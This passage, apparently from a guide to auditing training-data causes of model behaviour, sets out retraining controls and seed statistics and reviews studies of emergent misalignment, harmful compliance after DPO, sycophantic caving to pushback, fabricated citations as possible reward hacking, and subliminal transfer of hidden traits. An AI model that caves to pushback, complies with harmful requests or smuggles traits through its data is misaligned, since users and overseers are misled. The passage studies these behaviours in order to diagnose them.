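
An auditor can measure the effect of the critiqued examples directly by retraining the model without them. However, the behavior can weaken just because the training set is smaller, and it can persist even if the removed examples helped cause it.

### The runs to compare

The auditor starts every run from the last checkpoint before the critiqued examples entered training, and changes only the data. With invented hedging rates, the audit might come out like this:

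| Model | Hedging rate |
|---|---|
| Before training | 20% |
| Trained on everything | 50% |
| Critiqued examples removed | 35% |
| Same number of random examples removed | 48% |
| Same prompts, revisions written without the critiques | 44% |

Removing the critiqued examples lowers hedging by 15 points, to 35. Removing random examples lowers it by 2 points, to 48, which is the effect of having less data. The critiqued examples therefore account for the 13-point difference.

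The examples removed at random should come from the whole training set, so that the mix of data stays the same. In Constitutional AI, for instance, removing every revision would leave about 271,000 helpfulness examples. Removing the same number at random would also leave about 271,000 examples, but about 198,000 of them would be revisions.

The 13 points include the effect of warnings that the reviser would have added without a critique. To isolate the effect of the critiques, the auditor has the reviser rewrite each first answer without a critique, reruns any later rounds and filters, and trains on the results. If the filters pass about as many revisions as before, the new training set is about as large as the original, so the auditor should compare the result with the full run, which gives a difference of 50 − 44 = 6 points.

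The critiques account for about 6 points of the 30-point rise, and revisions that would have taught hedging even without the critiques account for roughly 7 more. Another 15 points remain when all the critiqued examples are removed, so the log can't explain them.

New revisions may also differ from the logged ones for reasons unrelated to the critiques, for example because the developers have since updated the reviser. Training another model on revisions regenerated with the critiques visible to the reviser would reveal this. If that model hedged 47% of the time, the critiques would account for only 3 percentage points.

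For the other routes, the auditor trains on the same replacements used in the influence estimates. In the score route, for example, these are labels recomputed without the critiques.

Finally, the auditor can add the critiqued examples to the training data of a model that lacks the behavior. This tests whether the examples were sufficient to cause the behavior, while removal tests whether they were necessary. It can therefore reveal an effect that removal misses because another cause, such as the pharmacists' answers in the earlier example, also produces the behavior. This comparison needs a control too, in which the auditor adds the same number of random examples.

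### How many seeds the 6 points need

Suppose the auditor trains three seeds per condition and the rates within each condition have a standard deviation of 3 points. The t statistic, which divides the gap by its standard error, is

t = (50 − 44) / (3 × √(1/3 + 1/3)) = 6 / 2.45 = 2.45

With three runs on each side, t has to exceed 2.78 for an effect to be significant at the 5% level. The effect of the critiques does not meet this threshold. The 13-point effect of the critiqued examples does, with a t of 5.3.

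The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 12.8 points, so the critiques may have had no effect or may account for nearly all of the 13 points. An auditor who reported only that they had "no significant effect" would mislead readers.

A fourth seed would raise t to 2.83, above the new threshold of 2.45, if the gap and the standard deviation stayed the same. But an auditor who keeps adding seeds until the result is significant will get too many false positives, so the auditor should fix the number in advance. If the true gap is 6 points, six seeds per condition would detect it about 88% of the time.

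In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open model, on 5,900 examples of wrong career advice. This produces emergent misalignment, meaning the model also gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects. About 45% of the fine-tuned model's test answers were misaligned. They trained 12 models per condition, one for each combination of four initializations and three orders of the data.

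Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate. Removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. So although every example contained bad advice, some diluted the effect of the others. A 5-point drop, like the one from removing the highest-scoring examples, would not be statistically significant with the three seeds and 3-point standard deviation of the hedging example.

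Paulo and colleagues also repeated some of the remaining examples so that every run had the same number of updates, and the results hardly changed. An auditor can do the same as a second control for training set size.

### Harmful compliance in OLMo 2

*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, 2026) reports a case in which removing training examples worked. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models. DPO training on 378,000 preference pairs had accidentally caused OLMo 2 7B to comply with harmful requests that included a formatting instruction. One prompt asked for a message of no more than 50 words spreading false information about a competitor. The model never complied before DPO and complied 95% of the time afterward. Without the word limit, it refused both before and after.

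Xiao and Aranguri ranked the preference pairs with a probe direction, removed the top 30,000 (8% of the data), and repeated DPO from the same starting checkpoint. On 120 requests from real conversations, the resulting model gave 63% fewer harmful responses than one retrained on all the data. The probe also beat rankings by gradients and by a judge model, except when the smallest number of pairs was removed, where both did better than the probe. An auditor should therefore try more than one cutoff before judging a ranking.

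Swapping the preferred and rejected answers in the same 30,000 pairs reduced harmful responses by 78%. At the start of DPO, a swapped pair pushes the weights as hard as the original did, but in the opposite direction, so swapping changes the training roughly twice as much as removing the pairs does. The 63% reduction from removal is therefore the better estimate of what the pairs contributed. Swapping is mainly useful for repairing the model's behavior.

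Twenty models wrote the answers in this dataset, and the largest reduction, 84%, came from dropping every pair that contained an answer by any of four of them. If all twenty contributed equally, those pairs would make up about 37% of the data, so this result needs a control that drops the same number of pairs at random. The identity of the four is also uncertain, since each way of ranking the pairs produced a different set.

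Xiao and Aranguri checked that the filtered model could still do other things, which matters because a model that refuses everything would also produce no harmful responses. Its scores in mathematics and instruction following stayed about the same, though it refused harmless requests slightly more often. Swapping labels lowered accuracy in mathematics somewhat. In the hedging audit, the equivalent check is whether the model trained without the critiqued examples still gives correct doses.

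This was a favorable case for removal because the behavior was new and its cause was visible in the data. The model had refused these requests before DPO. In the five highest-ranked pairs, the preferred answer complied with a crude or explicit request and the rejected answer refused. The critiques in an audit might be as clear if most of them are about missing caveats.

### Behaviors that survived filtering in OLMo 3

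In a 2026 Alignment Forum post, Rosser and Lee tried the same approach on ordinary assistant habits and mostly failed. The habits included using bold type, presenting both sides of a question, leaning politically liberal, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They started from OLMo 3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning that concentrates on mathematics, code and instructions, and fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, 1% of the published supervised fine-tuning data.

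For each habit, the training examples were ranked with a probe, a judge model, activations and EK-FAC, and the model was retrained without the top 10%. Except for refusal, this generally worked no better than removing examples at random. Removing 25% did not help much more.

Rosser and Lee removed 2,500 examples and retrained the model, but it told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. Only 50 of the original examples, about 0.2%, contained "valid" together with a word such as "feeling" or "concern".

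Editing the examples instead of removing them had no effect on the behavior either. Deleting every marker for bold type from the training data did not change the share of answers with bold type.

After filtering with a probe, the retrained model made fewer references to ethical frameworks, but apparently because the fine-tuning had failed to turn it into an assistant. It behaved like the model before fine-tuning on every other measured habit as well. Without those other measurements, an auditor would have credited the filter with the reduction.

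Rosser and Lee then trained the model on coding problems alone and, in a separate run, on reasoning problems alone. Refusal didn't increase in either run. The other habits all appeared, though bold type and validating feelings were weaker. When they added the 25% of examples that ranked highest for refusal to the coding data, the model began to refuse. Removing those examples had weakened refusal, so it passed both tests.

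A critique that asks for caveats might teach a behavior like refusal, which depends on particular examples, or one like presenting both sides, which appeared after almost any training. Hedging resembles both, so an auditor can't assume in advance whether it depends on the critiqued examples.

### Finding the bad data and removing the behavior

Rosser and Lee checked that their rankings could work at all by mixing 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations. For each ranking method, they removed the 6,000 examples it ranked highest, retrained the model, and measured emergent misalignment.

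| Examples removed | Share of bad examples found | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 18.72% |
| Random | 50.3% | 13.94% |
| Top-ranked by EK-FAC | 70.8% | 12.15% |
| Top-ranked by activations | 67.6% | 6.14% |
| Top-ranked by a probe | 76.4% | 2.65% |
| Top-ranked by a judge model | 97.3% | 0.00% |
| All the bad examples, by label | 100.0% | 0.00% |

EK-FAC found more bad examples than the activation method (4,249 versus 4,058), but removing them left about twice as much misalignment. A method that is good at finding bad examples may not be good at finding the ones that affect the model's behavior, as the planted revisions in the section on influence estimates also showed.

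Random removal is also the right baseline here. It left the mix of good and bad examples almost unchanged and still lowered misalignment by nearly 5 points. Removing the examples EK-FAC selected lowered it by only 1.8 points more, which is within the sampling noise for 800 answers per model. The gap between EK-FAC and activations is too large to be explained by sampling noise, but differences between seeds could account for some of it.

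Paulo and colleagues found a similar mismatch on a dataset of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard, a classifier of harmful text, separated the two halves almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998 compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. Yet filtering by EK-FAC's scores changed the misalignment rate at least as well as filtering by WildGuard's. Kowal and colleagues also found that some bad examples produced much more misalignment than others, using four datasets in which half the examples were bad.

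These studies reach different conclusions about how good EK-FAC is, and they differ in their data, their prompts and the details of the calculation. An auditor therefore can't assume that a method that did well in one study will do well in another. The share of known critiqued entries near the top of a ranking is also weak evidence of how much hedging would fall without them, which an auditor can determine only by retraining the model.

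### Sycophancy without sycophantic examples

Training data can also cause a behavior even when no small part of the data is responsible for it. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied how often OLMo 3 7B abandons a correct answer when the user challenges it. They used 1,000 factual questions that every model in the study answered correctly at first, and 11 challenges such as "Are you sure?" The model abandoned its answer 12% of the time before DPO and 32% afterward.

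The roughly 260,000 preference pairs contained almost nothing that would directly teach the model to wrongly give in to users. Only 4% were conversations with more than one turn. The user corrected a fact in only 11 pairs, none of which showed the model wrongly giving in. According to a judge model's ratings, the preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less often than the rejected ones (5.93% versus 6.41%).

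Blank and colleagues then used Xiao and Aranguri's probe method to filter the data. In OLMo 2, removing 8% of the pairs had cut harmful compliance by 63%. Blank and colleagues removed 60,000 pairs, or 23%, but this did not reduce sycophancy. They also trained on random subsets of different sizes and needed at least 75,000 pairs to reach the full effect, so they could remove more than 70% of the data at random without changing the result.

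The cause was the choice of models that wrote the answers. In about half of the pairs, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had written the preferred answer and a 0.6-billion-parameter one the rejected answer. The larger model gave in to pushback 22.5 times as often. If one model C writes every preferred answer and another model R every rejected one, the reward that best explains the labels is

r(y) = ln [p_C(y) / p_R(y)]

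where p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models would write the answer y. This reward is high for anything C does more often than R. DPO can therefore push the student toward giving in, even if no pair contains an example of it.

To test this, Blank and colleagues trained on new answers from 15 pairs of models. The log-ratio of the two models' sycophancy rates explained 76% of the variance in the students' rates. They also kept the original Qwen answers and reversed the labels. The student gave in 35% of the time with the original labels and 0.6% with the reversed ones. (As with the swaps in OLMo 2, the reversal adds an opposite push, so the 34-point difference overstates what the original labels contributed.)

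A critic model could spread hedging in the same way. Suppose it slightly favors cautious answers, but its critiques discuss spelling, length and structure and never mention caveats. Each label might slightly reflect that preference. An auditor who removed every entry that mentions caveats would find no effect and might rule out the critiques as the cause, even though the critic was responsible. The better test is to rescore all the pairs with a critic that has different habits, or with the critiques replaced by filler, and train on the new labels.

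### What a null result can mean

Suppose that removing the critiqued examples leaves hedging at 50%, and that the auditor used enough seeds to rule out a large effect. The examples may have had no effect. They may have been redundant, because other examples taught the same thing. Or the model may have been inclined to hedge already, in which case almost any training that made it act as an assistant would have brought the habit out. Three further runs can tell these apart, with invented and idealized results:

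| Trained only on | No effect | Redundant | Already present |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critiqued examples | 20% | 50% | 50% |
| Pharmacists' answers | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Coding problems | 20% | 20% | 50% |

Results will rarely be this clean. For example, coding answers written by a model that hedges could carry a diffuse signal, like the one in the Qwen answers. Rosser and Lee couldn't rule this out for their coding-only run. An auditor could test for it by having a model that rarely hedges rewrite the coding answers, then repeating the run. If hedging still rises to 50%, the retrained model probably had the habit beforehand.

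Training data is often redundant. Paulo and colleagues got about as much misalignment from training on a random 5% of their bad advice as from training on all of it. Kowal and colleagues raised a 7-billion-parameter model's instruction-following score from 38 to 67 by fine-tuning it on real conversations. Fine-tuning on only the 5% of the data that one of their filters rated safest also gave a score of 67.

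A partial removal can also fail simply because it is too small. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, trained chess models while ignoring some of the moves made in reply to check. The models still processed those moves as text, but the moves did not count toward the loss. With a share f of the replies counted, the model's skill followed the formula

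logit(q_f) = logit(q_1) + ln [(f + τ) / (1 + τ)]

where q_f is the probability of a legal reply, q_1 is the same probability with all the replies counted, logit(q) is ln(q / (1 − q)), and τ measures how much the rest of the training data contributes to the skill.

Suppose hedging followed the same rule. If the full run hedges 50% of the time and the other data contribute nothing (τ = 0), removing a tenth of the relevant examples gives a shift of ln 0.9 = −0.105, and the rate falls to 47.4%. With τ = 0.15, a value from the chess models, it falls to 47.7%. Removing a quarter of the examples would leave it at 43% or 44%, depending on τ. With three seeds per condition, an auditor would probably miss the smaller drops, and so should first remove the whole group and test removing parts of it later.

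The formula is only a rough guide outside chess. It worked for a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge of capital cities but was much less accurate for several other skills unless Marosi and Antal fitted extra parameters.

### Taught and elicited behavior

If the model already had the habit before training, training elicited it more than taught it. Testing the model beforehand won't necessarily show this, because a model that hasn't yet learned to act as an assistant may not answer the question.

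Suppose, again with invented numbers, that before training the model gives usable answers to 40% of medical questions and hedges in half of those answers, so it hedges on 20% of all the questions. If training makes every answer usable and the model still hedges in half of them, the rate rises to 50%. The increase in usable answers would account for the whole 30-point rise, even though the model is no more likely to hedge when it gives a usable answer. The auditor should therefore compare hedging rates among usable answers as well as among all answers.

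This problem was severe in Rosser and Lee's experiment. The model gave usable assistant answers 14.5% of the time before fine-tuning and 49% afterward, versus 98% for the published model. To address this, they compared only usable answers, and they started the model's reasoning with "Okay," to put it into the role of an assistant. Either step moved the untrained model closer to the fine-tuned one on every habit, except that the opening word did not increase refusal. For some habits, the gap disappeared.

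They also took answers from the published model, cut them off just before the habit appeared, and had both the untrained and the published model continue them. The untrained model showed most of the habits by itself, except validating feelings and refusing, so fine-tuning seems to have taught those two. An auditor could do the same by cutting a hedged answer right after the dose and counting how often the earlier checkpoint adds a warning. The cut has to come before any word like "However", which would signal that a warning follows.

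Filtering out the critiqued examples doesn't always remove a behavior that training taught. It worked on refusal but not on validating feelings. When Rosser and Lee started from a checkpoint before mid-training and trained for four times as long, filtering worked somewhat better on validating feelings. This fits the idea that mid-training had already taught part of the behavior, but the earlier model was such a poor assistant that the comparison is hard to interpret.

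The choice of "before" checkpoint and test can change the conclusion even for the same model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models with three benchmarks. Preference training increased it in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. OLMo 3 7B scored between 60.5 and 83.9 on the three benchmarks after SFT, and preference training raised each score by 2.2 to 4.0 points. Blank and colleagues saw a 20-point rise from 12% because they used a different test. An auditor should choose the hedging questions before looking at any results and report the rate at every available checkpoint.

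Another sign of an elicited behavior is that the model picks it up from very little data. Marosi and Antal's chess models could already play most of a reply to check without having trained on any. Where there was more than one legal reply, a 64-million-parameter model gave its highest probability among them to the move actually played in 64% of positions, compared with 68% for a fully trained model. But it put about half of its probability on moves that ignored the check. Once the missing replies counted toward the loss again, models needed at most 0.10% to 0.78% as much data to reach a set level as they did from scratch. (If the warm-up steps for the optimizer count too, the figures are 3.1% to 7.5%.)

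A model might learn a rule quickly only because the rule is easy. To control for this, Marosi and Antal shuffled the names of the moves in a fixed way, which made a version that was equally hard to learn from scratch. Starting from the same checkpoints, the models needed 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn the shuffled version. An auditor could similarly pair each drug with a fixed warning from another drug, then compare how fast a model learns the true and the exchanged warnings. This would show whether the model already knew the warnings, but the cut-off answers are needed to show whether it tended to give them.

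Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a measure of how much a model absorbs from its training examples:

EDL = Σ_i [ℓ_i − L_test]

Here ℓ_i is the model's loss on example i just before it trains on that example, and L_test is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Suppose the loss on warnings starts at 3 bits and ends at 1 bit in two training runs of 1,000 examples. In the first run, the loss stays at 3 bits for 20 examples and then drops to 1, so the EDL is 20 × 2 = 40 bits. In the second, it falls steadily over the whole run, so the EDL is about 1,000 bits. The early drop in the first run suggests that training only had to select among the model's existing habits.

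An auditor can compute this without retraining if the developers stored each example's loss the first time the model trained on it. The auditor should count only the loss on the words of the warning, because learning the format of an answer also makes the loss drop quickly early on. Donoway and colleagues support the distinction between teaching and eliciting with simplified mathematical models, so relying on any particular number of bits as a cutoff would be unwise.

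### Cost and small stand-in runs

The hedging audit has four trained conditions, so running each with six seeds takes 24 training runs, plus any runs for adding examples back or explaining a null result. Ranking the data costs much less. Once Xiao and Aranguri had built their probe, scoring all 378,000 pairs cost about $30, while the gradient method cost $320 and the judge model $500. In Rosser and Lee's project, retraining took most of the time and money, even though they trained only a small set of added weights on 1% of the data.

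An auditor can reduce the computation without weakening the test. Every run can start from the checkpoint before the critiques, as Xiao and Aranguri's did, which avoids repeating pretraining. An auditor who studies several behaviors can also use the same full and random-removal runs for all of them, as long as the removed groups are the same size.

Retraining a smaller model reduces compute even more. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025), in *Small-to-Large Generalization*, trained language models of several sizes on ten different datasets and checked whether the same datasets helped or hurt at each size. Losses for a 57-million-parameter model generally tracked those for a 760-million-parameter one closely, although the small model used 175 times less compute. This held even on some tests where the small model's answers were no better than guesses. For a model using 370 times less compute,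 the match was poor on two of the six tests.

That is encouraging, but Khaddaj and colleagues compared whole datasets and measured loss. An auditor would remove only some critiqued revisions, a much smaller change than swapping Wikipedia for another source, and would need to predict a hedging rate instead of loss.

Marosi and Antal used models with 60 million to 1 billion parameters to predict how much withholding training data would delay six skills in 7-billion-parameter models, and their errors were small. However, they compared models at equal loss on the rest of the data, and the effect of withholding data grew as that loss fell. Over one stretch of chess training, the deficit grew by 1.39 logits for models trained on none of the relevant moves, but by only 0.22 for models trained on 30% of them. A small model that stops at a higher loss will therefore understate the effect of removing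 a whole group of examples, and will understate the effect of removing part of a group by less.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, saw the same trend when they filtered medical text out of pretraining. Filtering became more effective as models grew, and in the largest ones it slowed the learning of medical knowledge 7,000-fold, measured in compute. Both results come from withholding knowledge and skills. It is an open question whether they hold for a habit like hedging, which a larger model may already have before fine-tuning.

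Small models are less reliable for deciding which entries matter. When Paulo and colleagues used influence scores from Qwen and Llama models to choose which examples to remove from OLMo's training data, misalignment generally changed less than when they used OLMo's own scores. Scores from two seeds of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. Between different models, the correlation was mostly 0.3 to 0.6 on car advice and sometimes negative on career and educational advice. An auditor can reasonably use a small model to find out whether the critiques matter as a group, but should use the model under audit to rank individual entries.

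## Looking for causes the log does not name

In the invented retraining audit, the log couldn't account for 15 points of the rise in hedging. Even an effect of the critiqued examples may have a cause that no critique mentions, because training reinforces the whole answer, including features the critic didn't mean to reward.

### How training reinforces a feature nobody judged

Suppose a critic scores answers 1 if they contain a warning and 0 if they don't, and half of the model's answers contain one. Suppose also that the model compares a drug to a guard dog in 30% of the answers with a warning and 10% of those without. Answers with the comparison then score 0.75 on average and the others 0.44, so training will tend to make the comparison more common. Even a complete log of the critiques would not mention it, because the critic checks only for warnings.

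Supervised fine-tuning can have the same effect without any scores. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied Tülu 3, an open model with published training data. About 250 of its training examples correct a false premise, such as a question about when James Watt invented the airplane. After training, the model also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod when a question had the same form. When Murray and colleagues trained models on fewer of these examples, or added examples that answered questions with true premises in the same form, the models denied true facts less often and still rejected over 90% of false premises. Each of the 250 answers is correct, so a critic reviewing them one at a time would have had no reason to object.

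### OpenAI's search for the goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) describes a search for such a cause. After the launch of GPT-5.1, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher who had seen a few goblins and gremlins in its answers asked for those words to be checked too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175%, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a personality called "Nerdy". This personality's system prompt, the standing instructions placed before the conversation, included a request for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the "goblin" mentions, so its rate of mentions per response was about 78 times the rate elsewhere.

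OpenAI then compared reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures in 76.2% of the audited datasets. This reward applied only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose during training by nearly the same relative proportion without the prompt. GPT-5.5, which never launched with the Nerdy personality, mentioned the creatures even more than GPT-5.4. Its supervised fine-tuning data contained many examples with goblins and gremlins.

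OpenAI attributes the mentions of creatures to a feedback loop. The reward favored playful answers, some of which mentioned creatures, so the model mentioned them more often. Some of the model's answers then became fine-tuning data, which strengthened the habit. An auditor who looked only at the fine-tuning data would find ordinary example answers, with no sign of the reward that had favored them.

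### What kind of evidence each finding is

The findings differ in how well they support this explanation. In the table, a correlation means two things occurred together, a comparison holds something relevant fixed, and an intervention changes a suspected cause.

| Finding | Kind of evidence | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| "Goblin" rose 175% after GPT-5.1 | Correlation | Any other change to the model, or to what users asked |
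| Nerdy had 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of mentions | Correlation | The prompt itself, or the interests of users who chose it |
| The reward favored creature words in 76.2% of datasets | Comparison, same task | Creature words appeared in answers that were more playful anyway |
| Mentions rose in proportion with and without the prompt | Comparison, same training run | Something else in the run increased both |
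| GPT-5.5 had the habit without the personality | Correlation | Other differences between the two models |
| Mentions by GPT-5.4 Thinking fell after Nerdy's retirement | Intervention on use, not training | Other changes in use at the same time |

The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* reported that Nerdy "drove" 66.7% of the mentions, but a share of mentions doesn't establish a cause. The comparison of rewards is stronger evidence. OpenAI doesn't give the number of datasets, but 76.2% requires at least 21 (16 out of 21). If outputs with creatures were equally likely to score higher or lower in each dataset, and the datasets were independent, they would score higher in 16 or more out of 21 only about 1.3% of the time. The result is unlikely to be luck, but it could have arisen in the same way as the guard dogs' higher scores. OpenAI could have tested this by replacing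 "goblin" with a neutral word in each output and computing the reward again.

The rise without the Nerdy prompt suggests that the habit spread beyond the prompt the reward applied to. GPT-5.5 shows that a model can have the habit when nobody is using the Nerdy personality. It doesn't show that the habit can arise without the reward, because GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI had found the cause.

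OpenAI later removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. Such changes could test what caused the habit, but OpenAI made both and reports neither a matched control run nor the rate of mentions afterward. It also told GPT-5.5 in Codex, its coding tool, not to mention creatures unless they were clearly relevant, which suppresses the habit without showing what caused it.

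*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) draws a more cautious conclusion from a similar pattern. Fabricated citations rose from 4.78% in the base model to 56.66% at the last stage of training. The paper states that this increase doesn't show which reward was responsible, because the study compared checkpoints and did not change the reward.

### The retraining that could have settled it

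A controlled test would start four runs from a checkpoint that preceded the Nerdy reward:

| | Creature words stay in the fine-tuning data | Creature words filtered out |
|---|---|---|
| Original Nerdy reward | Run 1 | Run 2 |
| Nerdy reward made neutral toward creatures | Run 3 | Run 4 |

Comparing runs 1 and 3 would measure the effect of the reward's bias toward creatures, and comparing runs 1 and 2 would measure that of the fine-tuning examples. If run 4 still mentioned goblins more often than the starting checkpoint, something else would also be contributing. Each run would need several seeds and tests both with and without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI's account is probably right about the direction of the effect, but only runs like these could show how much of the rise came from the reward.

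In a controlled experiment reported in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B on data that included goblins. They rewrote the answers to 5% of the fine-tuning prompts to include goblins, then made new preference pairs for 5% of the DPO prompts, with goblins in the preferred answer. The trained model discussed goblins in about half of its answers to a set of standard benchmarks, so a small share of training examples can produce a widespread habit. Because the researchers added the goblins directly, the experiment doesn't test whether a reward for playfulness would produce them.

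### Subliminal learning

OpenAI could search for goblins because the word appeared in the data. In subliminal learning, a model acquires another model's trait from data whose content shows no sign of it. Alex Cloud and coworkers reported the effect in 2025. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model:

1. A system prompt tells one copy of the model, the teacher, that it loves a certain animal.
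2. The teacher continues lists of three-digit numbers.
3. A filter discards any continuation that contains anything except numbers and separators.
4. Another copy, the student, trains on 10,000 of these continuations without the prompt about the animal.
5. The researchers ask the student about its favorite animal, using 50 different prompts and 100 answers to each.

For wolves, the share of answers naming the animal rose from 8.9% to 50.4%, even though all 10,000 examples contained only numbers.

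This was the best result across several sizes of LoRA, and it depended on using the same default system prompt in training and testing. Without a system prompt in testing, the rate was 12.9%. The effect also disappeared when Nief and colleagues trained all the weights instead of using LoRA. They conclude that the effect is fragile. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) also reports large differences among three models, with Qwen the most affected and Ministral largely insensitive.

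### Why a shared starting point matters

The original theory assumes that teacher and student start from the same weights, θ₀. Here is a simplified version. Let d be the small change that gave the teacher its trait, so that the teacher's weights are θ₀ + d. Let J be the matrix of rates at which the model's outputs change with its weights. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. If the student takes one gradient step to reduce the squared difference, its weights move by

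Δθ = η JᵀJd

and the overlap between this movement and the teacher's change is

dᵀΔθ = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0

The overlap can't be negative for any input, so imitating the teacher on lists of numbers either moves the student's weights toward the teacher's or doesn't move them at all. If the student starts from different weights, its own matrix replaces one of the two J's, and the overlap can be positive or negative. The argument covers only a small step, and it doesn't guarantee that the student acquires the animal preference.

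*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested the condition on Pythia models with 160 million parameters. It compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a model without the preference, and counted the runs in which the student beat every control.

| What teacher and student shared | Runs that beat every control | Median gain in those runs |
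|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the pretraining data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of the pretraining data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared start is therefore not necessary, but it makes the effect much stronger. The medians cover only the successful runs, so the typical gain in the lower rows is even smaller. Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all the weights, contrary to Nief and colleagues' result in a larger model. Other pairs of models show no transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), a Qwen student named cats 2.0% of the time before training on an OLMo teacher's numbers and 1.2% afterward.

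Tang and colleagues then looked for what carries the preference. They drew random numbers that matched how often the teacher used each number, but not the order. These sequences kept 40% to 92% of the transfer in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo. In some models, a slight bias in word choice might therefore be enough to pass on a habit.

The effect also occurs with ordinary text. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), students trained on a biased teacher's faithful paraphrases. Their preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 points when the text was unrelated to dolphins and by 18.1 points when it contradicted the preference. The revisions in a critique log are more like these paraphrases than like numbers. If a reviser tends to hedge, a student from the same base model that trains on its rewrites of cover letters and recipes could learn to hedge about medicines, even though no revision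 contains a warning.

### A hidden trait in the scores

A trait can also pass from one model to another through scores alone. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had small models write lists of invented words or numbers and trained the models on those lists with GRPO. The judge was built on the same base model as the student and made to favor one animal. It scored each list by the probability it assigned to it, and the student saw none of the judge's text. Because training changes the student's preferences for other reasons too, Kim and Choi compared each run with one in which the judge favored a different animal.

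The student's preference moved toward the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid setups, after a correction for the number of setups tested. In the other 29, the transfer may be absent or too small to detect. Even in the 17 setups, the relative probability of the two animals' names differed between the paired runs by only about 2% to 18%, and there was little evidence that the students' actual answers had changed.

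To check the cause, Kim and Choi split each score into the average of the two judges' scores, c, and half the difference between them, s. They then trained on

r = c + αs

With α = 1, the reward is the judge's ordinary score. With α = 0, both runs get the same reward. Setting α to 0 removed the transfer in both setups tested, although the models changed as much overall as before. The goblin investigation did not include this kind of intervention.

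An auditor could use the same test on a critic suspected of hedging. The second critic would be the same model prompted to be blunt, and the auditor would train on the average of the two critics' scores. An auditor could also replace the critic with one from an unrelated model family. Kim and Choi detected no transfer from judges built on other models, but such a swap doesn't eliminate the risk. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes preference pairs, selected with a hidden trait in mind, that passed the trait to unrelated models. The paper also presents a method that uses such data to recover prompts reflecting the trait, so an auditor may be able to find some hidden traits without knowing what to look for.

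### Predicting side effects before training

Bhalla and colleagues tried to predict behavior changes from the data instead of starting from a changed behavior. They studied Dolci, the preference dataset used for OLMo 3, with Llama 3.1 8B as the model. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's activations into many features, which often correspond to recognizable concepts such as bold type or refusal.

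They ran the preferred and rejected answers through the model, grouped related features into clusters, and measured which clusters were more active in the preferred answers. They expected DPO to strengthen these clusters. After training, they sampled answers from both the original model and the DPO-trained model and measured how much each cluster had changed. Predicted and observed changes matched with an R² of 0.9.

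R² is the share of the variation in one quantity that a straight-line prediction from another accounts for. Here, the variation is in how much each cluster changed. With an R² of 0.9, the typical prediction error is √(1 − 0.9), or about 32%, of the error from guessing the average change for every cluster. An R² of 0.9 doesn't mean that the method predicted 90% of the new behaviors, or that the preference data caused 90% of each change. The test prompts also came from Dolci, so the match could be worse for other questions.

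For behaviors limited to particular kinds of prompt, R² was 0.58, and the typical error was 65% of the error from always guessing the average. These behaviors are harder to predict because the relevant prompts often make up only about 0.1% of the data. An auditor would also be least likely to think of them. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging*, which presents the same research, gives examples including praise for nonsensical physics theories and invented links in answers on sensitive topics. Probably no critic asked for invented links, but an answer with links may look more helpful.

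Bhalla and colleagues then tried to prevent four such behaviors by changing the data or the training. The best method reduced all four on average, but the reduction was statistically significant only for the invented links. Filtering out examples of one odd genre of fan fiction didn't stop DPO from strengthening that behavior. The supervised fine-tuning data contained a much larger cluster of similar stories, so the model may have learned the behavior before DPO began.

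*Where Do LLM Values Come From?* was less successful at predicting how training changes a model's ranking of 265 values, such as playfulness or sensitivity to mental health. The predictions generally correlated with the observed changes, but the researchers call the results "somewhat inconclusive" and suspect that their approximations were too simple. Many of the values also rise and fall with the model's general tendency to refuse, which may explain much of the correlation. One failure involved a dataset meant to teach harmlessness. Its preferred answers were safer than the rejected ones but less safe than those the model already gave, and the model became less safe. An auditor should therefore compare the preferred answers with the model's own as well as with the rejected ones.

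### A search procedure

These investigations suggest the following order of work:

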